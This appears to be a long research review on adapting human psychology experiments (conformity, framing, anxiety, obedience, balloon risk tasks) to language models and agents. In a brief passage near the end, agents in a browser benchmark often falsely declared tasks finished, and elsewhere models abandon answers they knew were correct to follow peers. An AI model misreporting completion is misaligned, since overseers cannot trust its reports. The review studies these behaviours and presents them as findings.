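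Two older Llama models also took the Asch task, and without a persona they almost never conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. When the prompt included the agreeable persona and named the experiment, Llama 3.3 70B followed the majority on 46.2% of the textbook items but only 3.8% of the invented ones. A researcher who used only the textbook items might have reported a successful replication of Asch. For gpt-oss-120B, the corresponding figures were 96.7% and 85.8%, so its conformity depended much less on familiar content. These results cannot be generalised to other models or tasks, and all six models in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's study followed the group on some questions.

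The framing effect also appeared only when the experiment was named. In the blind condition, gpt-oss-120B nearly always chose the safe option. In the named textbook condition, it chose the safe option 99.4% of the time when the outcomes were gains and 37.5% of the time when they were losses. The effect was even larger with invented content, which suggests that the model was not recalling a particular published number. But it may have learned the general pattern that framing experiments produce in people, which it could still apply to new content.

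Anchoring worked differently. The suggested number had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's answers when the model could already answer the question, but the model more or less repeated the number when the quantity was invented. The experiment's name made almost no difference. Bose notes that repeating the anchor may not be a bias at all, because the anchor was the only information the model had about an invented quantity. People who know something about a quantity usually move their estimate part of the way towards the anchor. Testing for this in a model would require questions that it can partly answer.

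Sunk cost is the tendency to continue with a failing project because of what one has already spent on it. gpt-oss-120B never showed this tendency, but the items made the sensible choice easy by stating that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. The result shows that the model followed this information whether or not the item mentioned an earlier investment. It might behave differently if it had to work out the prospects itself.

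The personas did more than make the model more or less suggestible. The sceptical persona eliminated conformity in all three models but reversed the framing effect in gpt-oss-120B when the prompt named the experiment. In that case, the model chose the safe option less often for gains than for losses, by 31.9 points in the textbook scenario and 45.6 in the invented one. Bose had planned to summarise in a single score how well each effect replicated, but dropped the idea after seeing the results because the score hid these differences.

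### What the name and the new content can prove

The phrase "conformity experiment" names the behaviour under study, so it could act as an instruction to conform as well as help the model recognise the experiment. Bose suggests checking this by giving a task the wrong name. If gpt-oss-120B stopped conforming when the prompt called the line task an anchoring study, the name would probably matter more than recognition of the task. The persona sentences have the same weakness, since "comfortable disagreeing with others" is close to an instruction not to conform.

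The evidence is also narrow. Four of the five tasks used only gpt-oss-120B, and each task had one scenario per type of content. The larger framing effect with invented content could therefore come from something peculiar to the logistics story. The invented tasks were also harder for some models than others. Working alone, the Llama models got up to 10% of the symbol items wrong, while gpt-oss-120B made almost no errors. Bose also cannot rule out that items like the invented ones appeared in the models' training data.

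Even so, the blind condition is useful and easy to add to any conversion. If an effect appears only when the prompt names the experiment, researchers should not describe it as the model's ordinary behaviour. An effect that appears in the blind condition needs further tests, because the model may have recognised the experiment anyway.

### Three ways a conversion can fail

The two experiments that Bose set aside failed for reasons that could affect many others. One tested reciprocity. A scripted peer either did or didn't do the model a favour, then made a burdensome request. With the agreeable persona, gpt-oss-120B agreed every time, and with the sceptical persona it almost never did, whether or not it had received the favour. Bose calls this *persona dominance*, meaning that the persona determined the answer so completely that the favour could not change it.

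The other experiment was on false consensus, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their choices. Each simulated participant made a choice and estimated what percentage of the others would agree. But the "others" were repeated runs of the same model, which agreed with one another far more than people do. If 80% of the runs choose one option and each guesses that 65% will agree, they underestimate agreement by 15 points. gpt-oss-120B underestimated agreement in every condition, by 3.8 to 18.5 points. The similarity between runs, or *population collapse*, made the human effect appear to reverse, although the estimates were reasonable for a human population. The remedy is to compare the estimates with the choices of a separate group.

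The third failure, *safety selection*, occurred in the minimal-group task. Companies train models to refuse some harmful requests, and gpt-oss-120B sometimes refused to divide points by group. Naming the study raised refusals from 14.4% to 23.8% for the textbook groups, which were based on a preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. For invented groups assigned by coin flip, naming it lowered refusals from 19.4% to 10.0%. Both personas sharply reduced refusals, to 2.5% and 1.9% in the named textbook condition. Researchers can calculate favouritism only from the remaining replies, which are filtered differently in each condition.

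Unequal refusal rates can create a false difference between conditions. Suppose a model would favour its own group in 40 of 100 trials in each condition. In the blind condition it never refuses, so the researcher records favouritism in 40% of replies. In the named condition it refuses 20 times, always in trials where it would have favoured its own group. That leaves 20 cases of favouritism among 80 replies, or 25%. Naming the study seems to have reduced favouritism by 15 percentage points, although the model's underlying preferences were the same.

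If the 20 refusals had all come from the other trials, the researcher would have recorded 40 cases out of 80, and favouritism would seem to have risen to 50%. The researcher cannot tell from the remaining answers which happened, but can at least calculate the rate twice, counting all the refusals as favouritism and then none of them. In the first version of the example, this puts the true figure for the named condition somewhere between 20% and 40%, so there may be no difference between the conditions.

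Multiple-choice tests can easily miss refusals, because the scoring program looks for a letter and discards everything else. Bose's software at first recorded refusals as formatting errors because it searched for straight apostrophes and the model's apologies used curly ones. Refusal can also remove a model from a comparison. In Khadangi and colleagues' study, Claude repeatedly declined the client role and would not treat the questionnaires as measures of its own inner experience. These refusals are informative about Claude, but they are not equivalent to a low anxiety score.

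### GPT-4's anxiety scores

Hiding the experiment's name and changing the items do little to rule out extrapolation. Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) show why in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*. They gave a late-2023 version of GPT-4, now long out of date, 20 statements from a clinical questionnaire, such as "I am tense". GPT-4 rated each statement on a four-point scale from "Not at all" to "Very much so", for a total between 20 and 80.

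Without any other text, GPT-4 averaged 30.8, which indicates little or no anxiety in a person. When each statement followed a first-person account of a traumatic event, such as a car accident or a military ambush, the average rose to 67.8. Adding a relaxation exercise after the account lowered it to 44.4. Ben-Zion and colleagues use "anxiety" as a metaphor for these scores and don't believe GPT-4 has human emotions.

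The researchers shuffled the answer options, reworded the statements, and tried neutral texts about a two-chamber legislature and a vacuum cleaner, which had weaker effects than the trauma accounts and relaxation exercises. These checks make option bias and recall of the exact items less likely explanations. But text about a frightening ambush makes "very tense" a likely continuation however the researchers word the statement. GPT-4 could have extrapolated its answers from the many descriptions of how people feel after trauma and after relaxation.

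### The forecast test

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a way to check for extrapolation. They ask language models that took no part in the experiment to predict its result from the text alone. The procedure has four main steps:

1. Choose at least two forecasting models from companies other than the tested model's developer, and ask whether they know the study.
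2. Show them the text that the tested model received, and explain what the experiment measures.
3. Ask them to predict the score of a person who has read the text and of a model that has read it, using several wordings of the request.
4. Compare the predictions with the observed scores, using a margin of error fixed in advance.

If the forecasts correctly predict the direction and approximate size of the change, researchers cannot use the experiment to distinguish an anxiety-like state from a continuation of the text. Accurate forecasts don't prove that the state is absent, because an anxious model might give the same answers. If the forecasts miss a change that keeps appearing in repeated runs, researchers have a reason to investigate the model's internals, but they don't yet have evidence of a state.

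Orne had used a similar method with people. In his "pre-experimental inquiry", he explained an experiment to people without running it and asked them to respond as though they had taken part. If they described the behaviour that real participants showed, demand characteristics might account for the result. He wanted these people to come from the same population as the participants. Schulz and Scheuber instead require the forecasting model to come from a different developer than the tested model, because a copy of the tested model would share everything with it, and a correct forecast might reflect only that similarity.

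They applied their test to the GPT-4 study using Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, all older than the strongest models of late 2026. None of the models' responses mentioned knowing the study. When asked about a person, all three models predicted the rise after the trauma accounts, the fall after the relaxation exercises, and the approximate size of each. The published result is therefore what a well-read observer would expect of a person reading those texts. The forecasts were less accurate for individual combinations of account and exercise, so this conclusion applies only to the overall rise and fall.

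Schulz and Scheuber also repeated the experiment on these three models and GPT-4o, and all four models' scores rose and then fell after the relaxation exercises. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by more than any forecast. Schulz and Scheuber consider this a good starting point for research into that model's internal workings, but not evidence that it had been anxious.

The test has limits. A model may have been trained on text about a study without being able to describe the study when asked, and a forecast may be wrong for reasons unrelated to the tested model. Schulz and Scheuber have tried the test on only one published result. The test also tends to discard true findings along with false ones, because a model that shared a human process would often behave as forecasters expect, and the experiment would still count as uninformative.

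That is reasonable when someone wants to claim that a model has a human-like state, but it makes most conversions of famous experiments look weak. Researchers choose those experiments because people's behaviour in them is well known, so a forecaster is likely to predict a human-like score. The absence of conformity in PsyAgentBench's blind condition would be harder to predict from text about people, but it is not evidence of a process shared with them.

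### An audit of 43 studies

Schulz and Scheuber then examined 43 studies that described AI systems in psychiatric terms or produced a comparable state in them. The studies used many methods, not just multiple choice. The first requirement was to compare the system with an identical copy that had not had the same experience, show a change in what the system could do or tended to do, and record how long the change lasted. Eleven studies met all of this requirement. Another 25 met only part of it, often because they recorded just a questionnaire score.

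None of the studies of systems trained on text had ruled out extrapolation, either with a forecast or with the equivalent test for further training. In that test, researchers give the training material, or a description of it, to a copy of the model from before the training. If the copy behaves like the trained model, reading alone may explain the change. In 13 studies, the published data were evidence for some explanation other than a process shared with people. In 12 of those, a description, an instruction or a change in the content of the input was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect.

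Only three studies compared rival theories of the human condition, and none was conclusive. Claude Opus 5.5 coded the studies, and GPT-6 Astra repeated the coding independently. They agreed on the overall classification of 41 of the 43 studies, but less often on whether a study had excluded alternative explanations. No human coder has checked their work. One of the studies was Schulz's own.

The audit suggests that researchers should avoid describing the state they hope to produce. People, too, can be affected differently by a description than by an experience. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which some participants received a shock after seeing a face, some watched another person receive one, and some were only told that a shock would follow. All three groups later reacted to the face when they could see it clearly. When it appeared too briefly for them to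 notice, only those who had received a shock or watched someone receive one reacted.

Schulz's study tried to give language models an experience of this kind. In each of 16 pairs, two identical copies of a small model carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. The copy with control later learned a new task faster in every pair. Nothing in the copies' input described helplessness, so they had much less to extrapolate from than a model reading an account of an ambush. But Schulz had not yet checked whether copies that only read about these histories would show the same difference.

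## Conformity: one experiment converted in several ways

Besides Bose, at least six research teams have converted Asch's conformity experiment for language models, each with its own task, answer format and description of the group. Their results range from no conformity to nearly complete conformity, partly because the teams did not all measure the same kind of influence.

### Two reasons to follow a group

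Psychologists distinguish two kinds of influence that lead people to conform. In *informational influence*, people treat the behaviour of others as evidence, as when a driver follows other cars around a closed road, assuming that their drivers know the way. In *normative influence*, people go along to gain acceptance or avoid rejection, as when a dinner guest praises a bad soup because everyone else has praised it. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, trace the distinction to a 1955 study by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, and add that normative influence is more likely when other people can see the answer.

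Asch made the correct line obvious so that his students would have little need for information from the group. Their errors were therefore more likely to come from a wish to fit in, although some students did decide that the group was right. To detect this normative influence in a model, a conversion likewise needs a question that the model answers with high confidence and a reason for the model to agree with its *peers*, the simulated participants who answer first. It would also help if the model's written answer showed that it could identify the correct option.

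### How sure the models were on their own

The earliest of the six conversions, *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), replaced the lines with factual, reasoning and opinion questions, some with lettered options and some with open answers. The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, all small and now long out of date. For questions with a right answer, they kept only those that a model answered correctly alone, then showed the model up to nine peers who all gave the same wrong answer. All four models followed the peers to some extent. Llama 3 8B's accuracy barely fell when the peers gave a random mixture of wrong answers instead, so the peers' agreement mattered and not just the group setting.

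But a model can answer correctly without being certain, and informational influence predicts that it will conform more when it is less certain. Zhu and colleagues found that models had been more confident on the questions where they never yielded than on those where they did. Across 57 school and university subjects, Llama 3 8B conformed more in the subjects it knew less well (correlation −0.78).

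BenchForm, the benchmark in Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, is even less suited to isolating normative influence. Its 3,299 multiple-choice questions come from a collection of hard reasoning problems, which the researchers chose because people conform more on difficult tasks. They tested 11 models, all now old, and report most results for the largest in each of five series: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model answered after six peers, in one of these group protocols:

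- **Correct Guidance:** the peers all give the right answer.
- **Wrong Guidance:** the peers all give the same wrong answer.
- **Trust:** the peers answer correctly in several earlier rounds and wrongly in the last.
- **Doubt:** the peers answer wrongly in the earlier rounds and correctly in the last.

Under Wrong Guidance, Trust and Doubt, the "conformity rate" is the share of questions the model got right alone but wrong in the group. It averaged 23.5%, 31.3% and 47.2%, respectively. The Doubt figure is better described as distrust than as conformity to the peers' current answer, because the peers are right in the final round and a model that errs has disagreed with them. In all three, the rate counts every wrong answer, even one that no peer gave.

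Soffer and colleagues count only the peers' answer as conformity, but their test of whether a model was certain of its own answer is weak for the smaller models. They kept each item that a model solved once on its own. The smallest models, with up to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), solved 48% of the text version of Asch's line task. If these models either knew the answer or guessed at random among the three lines, they would have known 22% of the answers and guessed another 26% correctly, so more than half of the items they "solved" would be lucky guesses. The models with at least 27 billion parameters solved 96%, so luck could explain much less of their score. On this task, five of the twelve models conformed more often than Asch's students, and all five had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

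In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) ran a visual version of the experiment. They showed models images of lines, coloured squares or boxes of dots and asked which of two options matched a reference. They tested 12 freely downloadable models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Ovis families, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, all much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. As a stricter check that a model could answer correctly alone, they used only images for which it gave the correct letter a probability of 1 without peers. Some models still gave the wrong letter almost every time when enough peers had chosen it.

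When Bellina and colleagues made the colours harder to tell apart, Qwen2.5 32B conformed more (correlation 0.97), even though it had judged every image correctly when asked alone. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, they found no consistent relationship between a model's confidence and its conformity. This may be because they had excluded every image about which a model was unsure, but nobody has tested that explanation.

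Rajasekaran and Vasileiou instead used questions without a single right answer. They tested six models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini families. Each model first filled the blank in a sentence 100 times in its own words. In a sentence about the destruction of the rainforest, for example, GPT-6 Luna most often wrote "relentless". The researchers then put the model's most frequent word in a multiple-choice question with a competing word and two fillers. In most questions, the peers all chose the competing word.

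| Word chosen by ten peers | Average shift towards it |
|---|---|
| Another word the model had often written itself | 49 points |
| An unused word close in meaning to its favourite | 30 points |
| An unused word moderately close in meaning | 24 points |
| An unused word far in meaning | 0 points |

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou associate the model's own words with informational influence and the unused words with something closer to normative influence, though they don't claim that a model feels social pressure. The second label is doubtful because a word can suit a sentence even if the model did not write it in 100 attempts, and ten votes for it could be evidence that it suits the sentence better. The word far in meaning is the closest equivalent to Asch's wrong line, and no model shifted towards it by more than 2 points. This version shows that peers can change a model's choice between plausible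 answers, but provides no evidence of normative influence.

### Whether the models had a reason to fit in

Asch's students faced people who could think badly of them. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, point out that the peers in Zhu and colleagues' study are lines of text that cannot respond, so they cannot reward or punish the model. The same is true of every scripted version. Anagnou and Salge nevertheless think that a model may have an "emulated stake", meaning that it acts as though agreement mattered because it learned from text by people to whom it did matter. They propose testing this by placing models in real groups whose members can reward or punish disagreement.

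Researchers can also keep the peers scripted and change only who will supposedly see the model's answer. In Bito and colleagues' experiment, a model takes part in a meeting that must choose, for example, whether to display a banana or an apple. The researchers assign it a private preference, show it other members' opposing opinions and ask for its vote. In one condition the ballot is secret, and in the other everyone will see the model's name and vote. The peers' opinions are identical in both, so they provide no more evidence about the fruit in the named ballot than in the secret one.

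In groups with four peers, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 70B conformed more when the ballot was named. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the ballot but conformed much more when the vote would count in its performance review. Llama 3.1 8B did not respond to any of the changes. All six models predate the strongest models of late 2026. Bellina and colleagues found a similar pattern using 100 pairs of sentences, such as "Your answer will be visible to the group" and its opposite. Most of their models conformed more when the answer was public.

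This is the best evidence of something like normative influence in any of the six conversions, and the 100 wordings make it unlikely that one odd phrase caused the result. However, a model could produce the same pattern by extrapolating from stories about how people behave when others are watching. The performance review could also suggest that one vote is better than the other, which would make the peers' opinions more informative. Finally, Bito and colleagues told the model which fruit it preferred, so it could conform without contradicting any fact it had learned.

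They also examined the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B. In the earlier stages of processing, the sentence about a public vote changed this activity in a different direction from a sentence saying that the peers had seen the room. They suggest that the two kinds of conformity have different internal mechanisms. But two sentences with different meanings would probably produce different activity whether or not either caused conformity.

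Soffer and colleagues changed the peers' identity instead. Without group labels, their models followed seven wrong peers on 13.3% of items. When the researchers assigned the model to "Group Blue", the rate was 16.4% if the peers were also Blue and 4.2% if they were Green. Membership of a colour group is unrelated to skill at logic, so a model that treated answers purely as evidence should have ignored it. The rate was 17.4% when the model was told its peers were AI assistants like itself and 11.8% when told they were human, though the human figure did not differ significantly from the rate without labels.

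These results show that models respond to group labels, but they don't show that a desire to belong causes the response. Soffer and colleagues note that a model has no reputation to protect and suggest that it learned the pattern from text about people who trust insiders and doubt outsiders. The labels might also reveal that the study is about group bias, and the experiment cannot rule this out. In Bose's study, gpt-oss-120B conformed only when the prompt named the experiment.

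The models also failed to reproduce an important *behavioural signature* of Asch's experiment, a pattern it reliably produces in people. Asch's students made far fewer errors when one partner answered truthfully. In Soffer and colleagues' study, one correct peer without a group label left the average conformity rate almost unchanged, at 14.1%. Small and medium-sized models mostly kept following the wrong answer until the correct peers approached or reached a majority. This looks more like a response to the number of peers giving each answer than relief at having an ally. However, Bellina and colleagues found that conformity dropped sharply when a minority of peers answered correctly, so the difference may depend on the task or the models.

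### Whether the models knew better

Most of these versions record only a letter or a word, which cannot show whether a model knew the right answer when it gave the wrong one. Weng and colleagues tried to find out by asking two models about 514 answers that had changed in the group. Llama 3 70B's replies acknowledged the group's influence in 63% of its cases, and Qwen2 72B's did so in 3%. Since the researchers selected only answers that had changed, the group's actual influence probably did not differ this much between the models, so the interviews probably measure how each model explains itself.

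Weng and colleagues also describe a case in which Llama 3 70B reasoned correctly but still chose a wrong answer. This happened under the Doubt protocol, in which the peers were right, so it is not clear evidence of yielding to them. A better example comes from Bose's study, in which gpt-oss-120B sometimes wrote the correct answer and then overrode it to follow the group.

Asking a model to reason before answering can provide this evidence, but it also changes the result. In Soffer and colleagues' study, reasoning halved the average rate on the same items from 13.3% to 6.7%. They warn that written reasoning often omits the cues that influenced an answer, so a model that doesn't mention its peers may still have followed them.

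### The rates side by side

| Version | Response | Peers | Main result | Influence it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Letter or open answer | 1–9 | Conformity in all four models, usually more with more peers | Mainly informational |
| Weng and colleagues, Wrong Guidance | Letter | 6 | 10.0–39.7% in five models | Mainly informational |
| Soffer and colleagues, no group labels | Letter, with or without reasoning | 7 | 13.3%, or 6.7% with reasoning | Cannot separate the two |
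| Bellina and colleagues | One of two letters | Up to 10 | Nearly 100% in some models | Possibly normative, by comparing public and private answers |
| Rajasekaran and Vasileiou | One of four words | 10 | Shifts of 0 to 49 points | Informational |
| Bito and colleagues | One of two votes | 4 | More conformity in named ballots in four of six models | Possibly normative, by comparing named and secret ballots |

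The papers measure conformity differently. Weng and colleagues count any new error, while Soffer and colleagues count only adoption of the peers' answer. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou also measure adoption, but subtract how often the model chose that answer when responding alone. Bellina and colleagues measure the probability of the wrong letter.

Llama 3.1 8B conformed more than Llama 3.1 70B in BenchForm but less in the fruit vote. Under Wrong Guidance, the 8B model erred on 35.3% of the questions it had answered correctly alone, compared with 9.2% for the 70B model. In the named ballot, the 70B model followed its peers every time, while the 8B model showed little tendency to conform. The larger model may resist wrong answers to reasoning problems because it can solve them, yet go along with a group when the choice has no stakes. That explanation is plausible but untested. Bito and colleagues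 also used a compressed copy of the 70B model.

Task uncertainty is the best-supported explanation for the disagreements. Bellina and colleagues varied task difficulty directly, and Soffer and colleagues found that each model tended to conform most on the tasks that other models found hardest. Reasoning also has an effect, but it varies. When Weng and colleagues asked models to double-check their answers, the Trust rate fell from 44.4% to 22.8% for Llama 3 70B and rose from 30.5% to 45.0% for Qwen2 72B.

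Models also differ from one another, but these differences are harder to explain. Under Wrong Guidance, the rate was 95.3% for Qwen2 7B and 28.9% for Qwen2 72B. Soffer and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to larger models' ability to solve more of the tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions conformed less than the versions without that training. Among the newer models in the word-choice study, the shift towards another of the model's own words ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

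The effect of option format is still conjecture, because none of the six teams reports giving the same models the same questions with different sets of options. The effect could be large, because a model that abandons its answer when there are only two options has to choose the peers' answer, whereas with ten it can choose a wrong answer that the peers didn't give, which doesn't count as conformity.

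Models may also simply be repeating what they have just read, which would be neither informational nor normative influence. Zhu and colleagues replaced the list of identical answers with one sentence saying that all the previous participants had chosen B. Conformity fell, although the sentence described the same unanimous group. Repetition seems to explain part of the effect in their small models. It cannot fully explain conformity in the newer models, because a model that merely copied its peers would also have copied the words far in meaning.

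### Predicting how agents behave in groups

Someone who runs a group of AI agents may not care why they follow one another. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes research in which agents reached a consensus by adopting the most popular opinion. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that this conformity, together with a model's own bias, predicts when simulated groups become trapped in misaligned states. Soffer and colleagues add that scripted peers are less artificial for a model than for a person, because a model also receives a real agent's answers as text.

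The practical harm from conformity does not depend on its cause either. If three agents are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If two of them copy the first, the vote is right only 80% of the time. Soffer and colleagues recommend having every agent commit to an answer before it sees the others, which would prevent the copying whatever its cause.

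This is a good argument for measuring sensitivity to peers, but not for relying on a single rate. Following peers is useful when they are right, so a designer also needs to know whether a model can tell good advice from bad. Qwen2 7B could not, because it adopted the correct answer from its peers on 98.7% of the questions it had got wrong alone, but also abandoned the correct answer on 95.3% of the questions it had got right alone when its peers were wrong. Why a model conforms also matters when conditions change. Making votes secret should help if the model conforms because others can see its answer, but would do little if it conforms because the problem is too hard.

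## Choosing an option and acting over time

In the scripted conformity tests, a model names a line or votes for a fruit, and nothing happens to it afterwards. Most multiple-choice items are like this. A model can say it would disobey an order without ever having to do so. People often choose differently in an actual situation than when it is only described to them. If models do too, their answers to these items are misleading.

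### Described and real choices in people

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, described his experiment to 14 Yale psychology students and asked them to predict how 100 Americans would behave in it. A stern experimenter would order each participant to give another person an electric shock after every wrong answer, moving up one switch at a time from 15 to 450 volts. The students predicted that between zero and three of the 100 would reach 450 volts, averaging 1.2. In the experiment, the shocks were fake, but nearly all the participants believed they were real, and 26 of 40 (65%) continued to 450 volts. All 40 gave at least the 300-volt shock, after which the supposed victim pounded on the wall.

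The students' mistake shows that people can predict behaviour wrongly even after reading a detailed description. It doesn't show that people misjudge their own behaviour, because the students were predicting what others would do. One possible reason for the mistake is that a reader thinks about the 450-volt switch, while a participant decides up to 30 times whether to go 15 volts higher. A multiple-choice item worded "Would you give the 450-volt shock?" leaves out the 29 shocks that come first.

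*What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) compared imagined and real choices. Participants received £20 and could spend up to £1 on each of 20 trials to weaken or prevent a painful shock to someone else. They could keep the rest, which a random draw would multiply by up to ten. Twenty people played for real money and watched what they believed was live video of the shocks. Another 26 read a description and said what they would do.

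The players kept an average of £12.52, while the readers said they would keep £1.53. Every player kept some of the money, compared with 7% of the readers. When FeldmanHall and colleagues asked 88 other people to predict the difference, 74% expected the opposite, that people would do less harm when the choice was real.

The groups differed in the choices they faced as well as in whether the money was real. The players made 20 graded decisions, so they could keep 50p at a time and still reduce the shocks, whereas the readers answered one question about the whole £20. In a second study, adding details to the hypothetical version brought people's answers closer to real behaviour.

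Hypothetical answers don't always make people look kinder than their actions do. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations* describes an experiment in which 192 students answered a questionnaire of moral dilemmas. A week or two later, in a laboratory, they chose whether to let five mice receive a shock or redirect it to a single mouse. The shock was fake, but the students didn't know that. About 84% redirected it, compared with 66% of people who only imagined the same decision. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) reports that the students' answers to the hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did, but did predict how they felt and thought about the real decision.

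None of this shows that language models have the same gap. The written versions left out a stake in the outcome and a series of decisions in which each one changes the next. A program can restore the series of decisions, but letting a model act does not give it a stake.

### One balloon task in three formats

In a *vignette*, the model reads about one situation and gives one answer. In *replay*, it reads the record of a human participant's session up to a certain decision and gives its own next choice. The researcher scores that choice, then adds the person's actual choice to the record in its place and asks the model for the next one. In an interactive version, the program carries out the model's choice instead.

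If h is the history before a decision, the difference between the last two formats is what the program adds to it:

- **Replay:** new h = h + the person's choice + its outcome
- **Interaction:** new h = h + the model's choice + its outcome

In the balloon risk task, each pump adds a point, but a burst at a hidden limit wipes out any points not yet banked. A vignette might say that a balloon holds 12 points and ask whether to pump again or cash out. If a model answers "pump", that shows its choice at 12 points, but not when it would stop or whether a burst would make it more careful with the next balloon.

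Replay covers many more decisions but can give a false impression of the model. In the human data behind *mini-psych-agent*, people pumped an average of 36.7 times per balloon, and about a third of the balloons burst. Each of the others ended in a single cash-out, so 98% of the recorded decisions were pumps. A model that always pumped would match people on 98% of decisions in a replay, but if it played the game itself, it would burst every balloon and earn nothing. Replay hides this because the game follows the recorded person's choices, including when to cash out, whatever the model chooses.

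An overcautious model can also look human in a replay. If it had a 16% chance of cashing out at every step, it would still agree with people on 84% of their pumps, because after each disagreement the program returns it to a balloon that the person kept pumping. Playing on its own, it would average about five pumps per balloon and reach 36 pumps on only about one balloon in 500. Small differences at each step that add up to very different behaviour over a session are called *compounding errors*.

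The actual results were close to this example. In the interactive version, agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash averaged between 1.5 and 5.3 pumps per balloon, depending on the model and its memory. All three are older or cheaper than the strongest models of late 2026.

Replay still has the advantage that every model faces exactly the same decisions. It suits researchers who want to know how well a model predicts people's choices. But it is a poor guide to how an agent behaves when it makes its own choices, partly because the replayed history may contain choices the agent would almost never make.

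*mini-psych-agent* compared the two formats on four other tasks, using DeepSeek and Qwen. In replay, the choices the agents proposed differed from the choices the program imposed 43% to 53% of the time. In a planning task about choosing doors in a castle, two thirds of the interactive rounds offered different second-stage options from the matching replay. The memory design with the highest score also differed between formats in four of the eight combinations of task and model. However, the replayed histories came from a neural network trained on human data, not from individual people, and the average benefit of memory did not differ reliably between formats. The agents therefore faced different situations in the two formats, but four tasks are too few to establish how much replay distorts results in general.

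### Scoring behaviour that no person has shown

Agents acting for themselves may do things that nobody in the human data did, leaving no human choices to compare directly. MindGym, the set of 25 interactive text tasks in *mini-psych-agent*, therefore uses a separate neural network for each task. The researchers trained each network on human sessions to predict a person's next choice from everything that had happened so far. They then fixed the network and recorded the probability it gave to each of an agent's choices, based on the agent's own history. The score is the average logarithm of those probabilities, so it is higher when the agent makes choices the network predicts a person would make.

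Scoring each choice by the log of how often people make it rewards an agent for repeating the most common choice. Suppose people choose A 70% of the time and B 30%. An agent that chooses in the same proportions has an expected score of 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.61. An agent that always chooses A scores higher, at ln 0.7 = −0.36, even though its choices resemble people's less closely.

The researchers separate the two influences:

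expected score = −(H + D).

H is the *entropy* of the agent's choices, or how unpredictable they are. D is their *divergence* from the human network, which is zero only if the agent chooses each option with the probability the network assigns to it. In the example, the agent that copies people has H = 0.61 and D = 0, while the agent that always chooses A has H = 0 and D = 0.36.

They tested the three models with five memory designs, from no history to the whole session. On a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is the average score of people, giving the agents some form of memory raised their average from 0.66 to 0.89 across 23 tasks. This increase does not show that memory made the agents more human. The researchers could estimate choice probabilities for DeepSeek and Qwen on 20 tasks, and there greater predictability explained 76% to 95% of the gain under three of the four designs with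 memory. Under the fourth, which retrieved six relevant events, the divergence from people increased. The divergence was lowest when the agent saw the whole session, but no change from the memoryless version was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The *N-back* task shows how the score for compatibility with people can mislead. Participants see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Always answering "no match" earns a better compatibility score than real people do, because most letters don't match. Without memory, GPT-5.6 Luna answered "no match" 96.3% of the time, and its accuracy was 49.7%, about chance, when matches and non-matches were weighted equally. With the whole session available, its accuracy rose to 77.5%, but its compatibility score fell.

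In the castle task, GPT-5.6 Luna with full memory scored higher than people, but it repeated its first choice of door on 95.8% of successive rounds, compared with 49.5% for the network trained on people when it played by itself. A model can therefore have a high average score on single decisions and still behave very differently from a person over a whole session.

The networks, which substitute for people, predicted new human sessions well, but the researchers had to assume they were also accurate on histories that people rarely produce. Asking people to continue some of the agents' histories would test that assumption. The tasks are also still presented as text, so the Stroop test, for example, states the ink colour in words.

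### Ten experiments in a web browser

In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had agents take experiments on web pages like the ones online participants use. The agents saw the pages as screenshots, with a list of the things they could click or type in. The ten experiments had 16 to 200 trials each.

Fernandez and colleagues score every session at three levels. The first is completion, which they assess with five checks, such as whether at least 80% of the trials have answers and whether the session reached its end. The second is accuracy compared with people in the original study. An agent's score is Φ((x − μ)/σ), where x is its result and μ and σ are the human mean and standard deviation. This is the share of a bell curve that lies below x, so an agent that matches the average person scores 0.5.

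The third level covers 39 behavioural signatures. A session gets one point for a signature if the predicted pattern appears and passes a significance test, half a point if the pattern appears but fails the test, and no points if it is absent or reversed. The overall score weights the three levels at 15%, 35% and 50%.

The main study used Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3-VL 235B, all low-cost and weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. Each model took each experiment ten times, for a total of 400 sessions. Only 167 sessions passed every completion check. Among the other 233 sessions, 30 ran out of time, one ran out of steps, and the software stopped 11 after repeated failed actions. In the remaining 191, the agent declared the task finished when it wasn't.

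Many sessions also had too few usable trials to test a signature. The table gives one signature from each experiment and counts only the sessions with enough usable trials to test it.

| Experiment | Pattern expected from people | Sessions that showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a grid for rewards | Avoiding dangerous tiles | 19 of 33 |
| Risky choices with marbles | Taking the risk more often as its expected value rises | 16 of 23 |
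| Repeated games | Cooperating after the opponent cooperates | 12 of 12 |
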